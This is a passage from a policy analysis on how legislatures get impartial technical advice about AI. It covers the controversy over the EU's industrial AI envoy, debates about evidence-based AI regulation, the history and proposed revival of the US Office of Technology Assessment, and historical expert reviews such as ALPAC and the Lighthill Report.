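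Companies can also influence the technical standards that support a law. A committee called JTC 21 writes the standards that firms can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Few politicians will read these standards, so it is important to know who writes them. A complainant questioned how open the committee's work was and how varied its experts were, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make improvements (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

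### The industrial AI envoy

People know whom a lobbyist works for, but they can more easily forget an official adviser's link to a company, because the adviser speaks with the government's authority. This is why the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI caused a dispute in June 2026, even though the post was unpaid and part-time.

Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company, and used to run the software company SAP. He is to advise von der Leyen and Virkkunen until 31 March 2027 and write an "evidence-based" report. His work covers data centres, chips, language models and how EU law fits with innovation. The European Commission explained in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that his experience was "not immediately available to the same extent in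 the Commission". It said that it had checked for conflicts of interest before appointing him, and that he would suspend his seats on the board of the software company C3.ai and on Google Cloud's advisory body.

Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment a week later. In their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), they pointed out that Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and had recently pressed for industrial AI to be taken out of the AI Act. They added that Snabe still owned C3.ai shares worth over $4 million. He also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power generation for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon and Nvidia.

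Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also objected and asked the Commission to publish the selection procedure, Snabe's declaration of interests and the full conflict assessment, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). E&E News' *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member who had worked on the AI Act, as saying of Siemens that "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". It also reports that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier. Van Sparrentak's remark goes too far, because Snabe only advises the Commission, which makes the decisions.

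The Commission replied that it was "fully behind the AI Act" and that Snabe was there for "the other side", meaning innovation. This doesn't really answer the objection, since his brief includes advice on how innovation and the law should fit together. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that the Commission also mentioned "specific safeguards" for his return to industry. The members of parliament complained that it had not spelled out its safeguards.

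The Commission has a reasonable case for wanting an adviser like Snabe. People who have put AI to work in large factories mostly learned to do so in industry, and a rule that excluded them all would leave the Commission with advisers who had never done it. But the Commission could have heard Snabe as a witness, or paired him with an adviser who had no shares in the field. Suspending a board seat also does little about shares, whose value still changes with the policies he advises on.

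*TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that the Commission had not answered the campaigners' letter by September, and that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the appointment "undoubtedly violates" the Commission's ethics rules. His claim was premature, because the Ombudsman had only asked the Commission to reply. In November, the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) listed the complaint under conflicts of interest and lack of openness, but those headings describe allegations, not findings.

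In September, Snabe told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*). Siemens sells technology to factories, and Google Cloud would prefer Europeans to rent American models rather than build their own. An adviser with no shares could reasonably have given the same advice, so the commissioners can't tell from the advice alone whether these interests affected it. They need a second opinion even if Snabe is entirely sincere.

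### How much evidence should a government wait for?

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen wanted impartial evidence before the Commission acted on promises about AI. Companies that oppose regulation often ask for the same thing before governments act on the dangers of AI. Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before acting.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should guide policy and that policy should also produce evidence. Rules based on guesses may burden companies without making anyone safer. But much of the evidence is missing because nobody has to collect it. Governments can therefore encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Lawmakers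 can then base stricter rules on what these measures reveal.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a government that waits for strong proof of risk will tend to act late. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and choose what to release, and researchers find familiar harms easier to measure than new or widely spread ones. The published evidence is therefore likely to understate some risks. The paper cites the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation.

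One objection is that these examples are selective. The danger was real in both, so delay looks foolish in hindsight. Early warnings about technology can also be wrong. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because it feared people would misuse it. When it released the model that November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A government that had banned such models that spring would have done real harm for little benefit. A low bar for evidence also gives more influence to whoever makes the most dramatic claims, and von der Leyen's speech shows that the companies themselves may be the ones making them.

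Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for regulation, most of which would make companies reveal information, for example by registering models, reporting incidents and allowing outside risk assessments. They can therefore reply that they are not asking for bans on thin evidence. Such duties cost fairly little if the feared danger turns out not to exist, although the expense still matters, particularly for small developers. A company can also fill a safety report with reassuring tests. Protection for whistleblowers, another of the 15 goals, helps here because an employee can reveal what the report left out.

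The two papers therefore largely agree on what governments should do first. They differ more over what to do if the evidence is still unclear when a decision is due. Following the evidence works well when harm builds up slowly and officials can correct their mistakes, but badly when a technology changes faster than a legislature can act. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to saturation in about six months, and a bill often takes longer than that to clear committee. Lawmakers can partly solve this by writing the response in advance, so that a given test result triggers a specific duty without a new vote. They then have to pick the right test, which is difficult for dangers nobody has seen.

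Governments should also hold promises to the same standard of evidence as warnings when a mistake about either would do similar harm. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) accuses the European Commission of failing to do this. It quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and its "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. The paper argues that the policy imposes AI on people regardless of merit. The quoted wording only asks organisations to consider AI, though managers who want to please the Commission may treat it as a requirement to use it.

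### The price of each mistake

The amount of evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a company warns a health ministry that criminals will soon be able to use AI to break into hospital computers. The ministry can replace its old software now for €200 million. If the warning is false, half of that work would still have been useful, so €100 million is wasted. If the warning is true and the ministry ignores it, the attacks cost €900 million more than replacing the software would have. The ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that the warning is true.

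| Decision | Loss if the warning is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the software | €0 | €100 million | €70 million |
| Ignore the warning | €900 million | €0 | €270 million |

The ministry should replace the software, even though the warning is probably false. Replacing it has the lower expected loss whenever the probability *p* that the warning is true is above 10%, since the two expected losses are equal when 900*p* = 100(1 − *p*).

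Now suppose the same company tells a tax office that its model can replace most of the caseworkers, and the claim again has a 30% chance of being true. If the office dismisses the caseworkers and the claim is false, it loses €900 million through wrong tax bills and rehiring. If it keeps them and the claim is true, it wastes €100 million in wages. The expected loss is €630 million for dismissing them and €30 million for keeping them, so dismissing them makes sense only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. The two offices can therefore be right to make opposite decisions even if they find the company equally believable.

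If the health ministry uses the independent tester described earlier and replaces the software only after a positive result, its expected loss falls from €70 million to €41 million (0.3 × 0.1 × 900 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 100). The test is worth up to €29 million, which would pay for a very thorough one. But testing takes time. A delay that would allow another €100 million of damage if the warning is true has an expected cost of €30 million, more than the test is worth, so the ministry should replace the software at once. Casper and colleagues fear this situation, in which a request for more evidence sounds prudent but costs more than it saves.

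Real ministries have to estimate these losses, and companies have an interest in the estimates too, but the method still helps to sort the European decisions. Von der Leyen's flexible budget is like the hospital repairs, because money set aside for AI can pay for flood damage if AI disappoints. GPT@EC, the Commission's AI tool for its staff, costs about €7 million over three years, according to Shrishak and Birhane, and the Commission can cancel it if it doesn't save time. Shrishak and Birhane also count nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing, but those contracts date from 2020 to 2024, so most of that spending can't have resulted from talk of AGI in 2025.

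The EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years needs much stronger evidence. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and a government can't easily reverse course once one is built. Ministers deciding on the plan need estimates of how much computing Europeans will buy and what the extra power stations will cost, from people who sell neither computing nor power stations. They would learn little from a forecast that AI will soon reason like a person.

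## What can a legislature's own technical office provide?

Legislators can get advice from people with nothing to sell by employing their own technical staff. The US Congress did this through its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. OTA produced technology assessments, which are structured, non-partisan analyses of a technology and its policy options, written for lawmakers.

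In the 1960s, federal spending on research was rising, and the congressional committees that approved it heard mostly from the people who wanted the money. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress now has a similar problem with AI companies.

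### How OTA answered a question

Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, sat on OTA's governing board. They appointed the director for a six-year term, and the board's chair alternated between the two chambers.

*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes how the office took on a study. The chair of a congressional committee usually requested it, often jointly with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could usefully answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

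For each major study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. The staff looked for people who disagreed and did not ask them to reach a consensus. Panel members suggested approaches and criticised drafts, but the staff wrote the report and were responsible for its conclusions. After a formal review by staff and outside experts, the director approved the report and the board authorised its release. The report went first to the committee that had asked for it, and then to the public.

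OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2006 that many members of Congress "do not want to be told what to do" but want a reliable account of each option's advantages and drawbacks. Leaving out recommendations also protected OTA, because members of both parties could use the same report.

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 staff near its end, including temporary appointments, and 58% of its researchers had doctorates. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, and over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to short background papers.

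### Lie detectors

One OTA study that affected policy concerned polygraphs, or lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration planned to test far more government employees to find people who leaked secrets. OTA reviewed the research and found some evidence that polygraphs helped in investigating specific crimes, but very little that they worked for screening large numbers of people.

An example shows why screening is harder. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is leaking secrets and the test is right 95% of the time. It will probably flag the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 innocent people (999 × 0.05). A legislator who had heard only that the test was "95% accurate" could easily have missed how many innocent people it would flag.

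The administration suspended its plan in 1984, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for that law, so it was not due to OTA alone. But OTA's review gave legislators an assessment of the evidence by people who neither sold polygraphs nor wanted to use them.

### Slow, redundant and biased?

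Critics complained most often that OTA was slow. A full assessment took one to two years, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Supporters replied that OTA's staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way. Representative Rush Holt added in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, but this doesn't answer Walker's criticism, because a report can remain useful for a decade even if it came too late for the vote it was meant to inform.

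Slowness would matter even more for AI. Leading models mastered ARC-AGI-3 within about six months, so a two-year study of what models can do would be out of date by the time it was published. A study of who should pay when an AI system causes harm would stay useful for much longer.

Other critics thought OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the 1995 spending bill in the House, argued that the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had science staff who "can do the same thing". Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that CRS was busy with members' requests. Later events support Inouye. GAO produced no technology assessments until 2002 and only 16 between then and 2019. OTA produced 750 publications, many of them short, so the totals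 aren't directly comparable, but GAO clearly didn't take over the work when OTA closed.

The charge of bias centred on a 1984 paper about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote it for OTA and concluded that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" before balanced analysis. Experts at the missile defence office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also questioned the paper's accuracy.

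The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. Its director had consulted three reviewers, who praised the paper, but the Heritage Foundation objected that they were unsympathetic to missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) treats the refusal as the test that established OTA's independence, while the Heritage Foundation saw the paper as evidence of bias. Carter's technical judgement has held up well, since the United States never built a shield of the kind Reagan proposed. That is better evidence about the paper's quality than the reviewers' politics, though it doesn't show what the staff's motives were.

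OTA's rules also made some suspicion of bias inevitable. House committee chairs could request studies, and they were all Democrats from OTA's creation until January 1995 because Democrats controlled the House. Even a neutral staff would have spent much of its time on questions that Democrats wanted answered.

### Why Congress stopped the money

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising smaller government, and cut OTA's funding the next year. Packard called this "legislative rightsizing", though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Kinzler, 2026) argues that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, really aimed to weaken an independent source of advice and leave technology to the executive branch and business. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), published in the same left-leaning magazine, gives a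 similar account.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that keeps OTA's archive, argues instead that OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. The two explanations are compatible, since a Speaker who disliked OTA could easily close it if most members hardly noticed it. Those who knew OTA best did defend it. According to a document in the OTA archive, Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired its board, joined the Republican senators Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens and several Democrats in trying to restore its funding.

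### What filled the gap

Congress first turned back to GAO in 2001, setting aside up to $500,000 for a trial assessment. GAO chose to study biometric technology for border control, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It consulted 35 outside experts and published its report in November 2002. In 2019, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

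CRS answers members' questions on every subject before Congress, usually much faster than OTA did. Its staff can also give members personal advice. According to the American Institute of Physics, a 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration found demand for more such advice and a "modest gap" in help with finding outside experts. Some interviewees wanted a standing list of specialists to consult or call as witnesses. The study recommended strengthening CRS and GAO, but it did not consider reviving OTA, so its recommendation is not evidence against a revival.

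Lobbyists also fill the gap. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 360 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes a draft bill that AI lobbyists have offered to members. One provision would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A technical office could tell members which past incidents would have met that threshold, and whether anyone could show before a model's release that a risk was "imminent".

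### Who pays for the fellows?

Some members of Congress borrow technical staff from fellowship programmes. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains existing staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. These programmes bring in expertise quickly and cost Congress little, but they depend on outside funding.

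Critics object to the funders. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, was funding Horizon's fellows, and that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had helped pay for AI specialists placed in Senate offices by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. People worried about influence from industry and people worried about influence from donors focused on catastrophe therefore have similar complaints about different programmes. Transformer mentions only the complaint about industry links, and the centre that publishes it has received money from Open Philanthropy.

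A funder can influence Congress through its choice of fellows, even if the fellows do excellent, fair-minded work, much as a journalism donor can through its choice of reporters. Kosar thinks fellowships do more good than harm, especially if the fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". One reason is that AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Congress could still fund the fellowships itself, which would prevent donors from choosing the fellows, though it might attract fewer people.

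### The proposals of 2026

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The Republican, Jay Obernolte, is a useful ally because, according to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, OTA's "political baggage" still puts off many conservatives. All four sponsors of a similar bill in 2023 were Democrats. One of them, Sean Casten, said in a press release from Rep. Don Beyer's office that he felt able to judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity.

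The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security, has drafted two less ambitious bills.

| Proposal | What it would create | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology | A successor to OTA that must answer questions within two weeks | None specified | Introduced with about two months of the congressional calendar left |
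| Tech FUTURES | A ten-year legal basis for GAO's technology team | $13.4 million a year | Draft, seeking sponsors in July 2026 |
| Tech CONNECT | A science and technology adviser to Congress, with a small office | None specified | Draft, seeking sponsors in July 2026 |

Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the new office could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. This would help it keep up with AI, but an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI within a year has a conflict of interest similar to that of the European Commission's AI envoy. The office would also have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. Earlier versions of the bill did not advance, and if this one doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027,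 its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Kinzler points out that Congress does not strictly need a new bill to revive OTA, because it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. He thinks the Democrats could revive it very easily once they take office in January. Both chambers would still have to pass a spending bill that funds it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for OTA, but the final act included no money for it.

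The biotechnology commission's proposals would build on existing bodies. GAO has so far assessed technology under instructions attached to annual spending bills, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give that work a more secure basis. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser that the 2019 study recommended, but with weaker safeguards than OTA's. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally both belong to the majority party in their chamber, would appoint the adviser, and either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution. The office would also arrange monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries", a group Congress already hears from often.

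POPVOX, an organisation that works on modernising legislatures, has proposed a training office. Training could help members question a company's figures themselves, but it would not give them anyone to investigate the answers.

*Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, compares a stronger GAO team with a new OTA and favours having both, with different specialities. This makes sense if Congress will pay for both; otherwise, Tech FUTURES has the advantage of a team that already exists.

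### Will members use it?

The Federation of American Scientists argues that getting legislators to use a new office may be harder than setting one up. It bases this argument on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice affects decisions only when it is salient (it answers a question decision-makers have at the time), credible (it is technically sound) and legitimate (it comes from a process all sides consider fair). They also found that improving one of these qualities usually weakens another.

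OTA took years to become credible and legitimate. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the Republican vice chair of its board had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. Board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. But the Federation thinks OTA never became salient to most members. That seems too strong, given the polygraph study, but an ordinary member could request an assessment only with the support of a committee chair or a majority of a committee.

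The U.S. House of Representatives' 2023 bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, was meant to fix this by letting any member request an assessment and having the office try to carry out equal numbers for each party. Staff could also give quick briefings without review by the board. These briefings would make the office more useful to members, but its advice would be less credible if haste led to mistakes.

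Money could also be a problem. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, Takano (2024) asked for $6 million to restart OTA, which Will reports is still the most recent figure. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about the same amount on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. OTA's final budget, about $45 million in today's money, supported 143 permanent posts, or roughly $315,000 per post including outside contracts. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 19 people. If each of the 535 voting members asked one question a year and each answer took one analyst two weeks, the office would need about 23 analysts for those questions alone. If the new office solved OTA's problem with demand, it could therefore quickly have more work than it could do well.

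### Smaller offices in Europe

European parliaments have kept their technology offices going for decades, mostly with fewer staff than OTA had.

| Office | Who governs it | Main product | Usual time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States | Twelve members of Congress, half from each party | Long assessments | One to two years | About 200 staff |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, UK | Members of both houses, with outside scientists and parliamentary officials | Four-page briefings | A few months | A small staff, plus doctoral students on placements |
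| Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, European Parliament | More than two dozen members, drawn from its committees | Studies by outside research institutes | Often around a year | A small secretariat |

The British office, POST, was founded in 1989. Its advisers and doctoral students interview specialists, send drafts to outside reviewers and publish briefings that members can read in 15 minutes. Like OTA, it makes no recommendations. The European Parliament's panel, STOA, commissions longer studies from outside institutes. This gives it access to more kinds of expertise than a small staff could have, but finding a contractor takes time, and the panel has to check contractors for ties to industry.

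A detailed study can also be fairly quick. Germany's parliamentary office published one on generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer.

A $6 million American office would be much closer to POST than to the old OTA. POST's long survival suggests that short, neutral briefings can win lasting support from members. But in Britain the government's civil servants draft most laws, while Congress writes its own, so American legislators need more technical help. Congress could have a small office write quick briefings and leave long studies to GAO's larger team.

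### "Has AGI arrived?" in two weeks

Suppose a committee is drafting a bill that would require extra safety tests once AGI exists, and its chair asks the new office whether AGI has arrived. The staff should first ask the committee what depends on the answer. In this case, the answer determines when the safety tests become compulsory, so the staff choose several published definitions of AGI and check whether the tests would be required now under each one.

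They spend the rest of the first week collecting published test results and recording the harness, tester and date for each one. Early in the second week they call about eight specialists who are known to disagree, including someone from an AI company and an economist who studies work, and ask them all the same narrow questions. They then write four pages and give two outside reviewers with opposing views two days to find mistakes. This schedule leaves no time for a panel to meet or for the board to review the draft, so the staff must already know the subject well. Their central finding might look like this.

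| Definition of AGI | Who uses it | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General in topics, tasks and languages | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, since 2023 |
| Learns as efficiently as people | ARC Prize | Yes on unfamiliar puzzle games, unknown for open-ended work |
| At least equals the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues | Very likely in mathematics, but nobody has tested the full range |
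| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Not shown by any published evidence |

The committee would also want options. It could write one of these definitions into the bill and name a test for it, but developers would then train their models with that test in mind. It could drop the term AGI and tie the duties to specific abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, but it might fail to list an important one. Or it could apply the duties to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is easy to measure but would miss smaller models that become dangerous as training methods improve. As OTA did, the office would explain these drawbacks and leave the choice to the committee.

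The office could not assess unreleased models without access to the companies' systems. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, so tests of the best public model may not show what the best existing model can do. The staff also could not tell whether a model's training data had included questions like those in a test. They could quote OpenAI's figures on how often its agents complete research tasks, but could not check those figures without the company's records of the tasks and the failures.

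The 1972 law would give a revived OTA some power to get this information. A majority of its board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but if the board were split evenly between the parties, at least one member would have to vote with the other party. A company could contest the subpoena for much longer than two weeks. The law also forbids OTA to operate "laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", and it isn't clear whether running tests on a company's model would count. The office could avoid the question by hiring an outside tester, but the tester would still need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

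The adviser proposed in Tech CONNECT would have no power over companies. Federal agencies would have to give the adviser information on request, which could include results from government laboratories that test AI models. But the draft makes an exception wherever the law prohibits disclosure, and US law makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without authorisation. An AI company would probably argue that test results for its unreleased models are trade secrets.

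## How reliable are expert panels and commissioned reviews?

A legislature without its own technical office, or with a question too large for one, can commission a review from outside specialists. OTA also consulted outside specialists, but its staff wrote the reports. When the specialists write the report, its conclusions depend heavily on whom the sponsor picks and what it asks them. Funders have commissioned reviews of AI since the 1960s, so we can compare the early ones with what happened next. The two best-known reviews corrected real exaggerations but were too sceptical in some respects.

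### Machine translation in 1966

For about a decade during the cold war, the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid researchers to make computers translate foreign texts, mainly Russian science. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. According to Hutchins (1996), two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The others included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. The committee also heard from people who were still building translation systems.

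ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) covers the demand for translation as well as the technology. The committee found about 500 translators looking for work through the government employment service, and no requests for a full-time translator. It printed samples of machine translation, including one that turned the Russian for guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". It also cited a trial that compared people reading machine and human translations of Russian physics papers. Readers of raw machine output were 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When an editor had corrected the output, readers were still 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower.

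ALPAC defined machine translation strictly, as useful text produced without human editing, and concluded that for general scientific writing "none is in immediate prospect". It acknowledged that a breakthrough could come suddenly but thought this very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed that current systems were useless without editing but told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

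The committee wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Some people at the academy feared that funders would think otherwise, so Pierce added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Funders still abandoned machine translation. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* dates the NSF's return to the subject to 1985. The report wasn't the only cause, since the Georgetown University project, which ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding after 1963.

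Most of ALPAC's technical judgement was sound. The translations were poor, and the committee was right to recommend computer-made glossaries. Translators in a German trial had made a third fewer errors with them. However, the committee unfairly compared the new systems with a 1954 demonstration, whose builders had designed it around a small set of chosen sentences. Its worst mistake was to consider only the translation that US agencies needed, mostly from Russian, and overlook demand from businesses and bilingual countries. From 1977 a Canadian program called Météo translated English weather forecasts into French, a job repetitive enough for the technology of the time.

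### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, relied on a single reviewer. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill warned that the *Lighthill Report* (1973) was a "highly personal view" formed in two months. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) reports, from Lighthill's papers, that Lighthill charged the council £491.40 for 39 days' work. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited none of their papers.

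Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw promise in two of them, automation for specific practical purposes and computer models of the brain and mind. The third was a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots, and it included programs for general problem solving. He thought this part had largely failed, mainly because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers 30 options at each of 10 steps has about 590 trillion sequences to examine, and a computer 30 times faster can search only one step further in the same time.

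He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He judged handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and put the best chess programs at the level of English county club players. Meanwhile, respected scientists were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

The council published the report together with replies from four specialists. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the middle category had its own aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that the other two could hardly flourish without it. Publishing his dissent did little to limit the damage. An overview accompanying the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. Roger Needham, another of the four,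 had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities for AI at Edinburgh, the university with the most to lose from Lighthill's report.

Lighthill's forecasts were better than his reputation among AI researchers suggests. He was right to doubt his optimistic correspondents, because nobody built an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s or by 2000. But he was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks, even within the 25 years he considered. By 1997 banks had computers that could read handwritten cheques, people could dictate letters to a home computer, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. Deep Blue combined fast search with people's knowledge of the game, much as Lighthill said chess programs did, but he had underestimated how well such programs could play.

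Lighthill also expected AI to split into separate specialities with little in common. This described the field fairly well for decades, but one language model can now translate, write software and play unfamiliar games. These models are neural networks, and Lighthill had placed early work on such networks in a category he wanted to support. He wrongly assumed that a general system would have to come from the researchers who were then trying to build one.

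### Why sceptical reviews can mislead

Not selling AI didn't make ALPAC or Lighthill neutral. Agar shows that the research council gave Lighthill a steer before he began. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" and mentions the council's worries about cost. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so his view of research into general principles was predictable.

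The two reviews were not independent of each other either. Lighthill cited the American committee's conclusion on machine translation and wrote that nothing since had undermined it, so his agreement added little evidence.

The influence of the ALPAC and Lighthill reports lasted longer than their evidence justified. A finding that no machine can yet do something may become outdated, unlike a correct finding that a machine can do it. The reports were mostly accurate about what computers could not do in 1965 and 1972, but funders treated those limits as permanent. A modern panel could reduce this risk by printing a review date beside each negative finding.

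Sceptical mistakes are also harder to notice, because nobody can point to the discovery that a rejected project would have made, whereas money wasted on a failed project appears in the research council's accounts. Lighthill made such a mistake more likely by ruling out any speculation about the years after 2000. That was sensible for a forecaster, but a funder who ignores everything more than 25 years away will undervalue basic research.

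### The International AI Safety Report

Governments now have panels that report repeatedly, so a later edition can correct an earlier one. The International AI Safety Report began at a summit in Britain in November 2023, when the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice lists an interim version in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, but Bengio and his writers control the text. They summarise research on general-purpose AI and its risks but do not recommend policies.

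The report lists its contributors' employers, which include universities, think tanks and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models. Readers can identify some conflicts of interest from this list, but not shareholdings or consultancy fees. The writers can use what companies publish or choose to share, but cannot require them to disclose more.

The 2025 edition reported that some experts expected capabilities to advance slowly, others rapidly and others extremely rapidly. This was an honest account of their disagreement, but without probabilities it gave a minister little to plan with.

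A yearly report can be out of date when it appears. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and 15 days later OpenAI announced o3, whose results were so much better that Bengio added a note about them. The 2026 edition found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's May result for Anthropic's Mythos preview, mentioned earlier, was just over three hours. Since October 2025 the report's team has also published shorter updates between editions.

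### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. One of its purposes, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, is to help governments distinguish "between hype and reality". More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years, as Minkara notes. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

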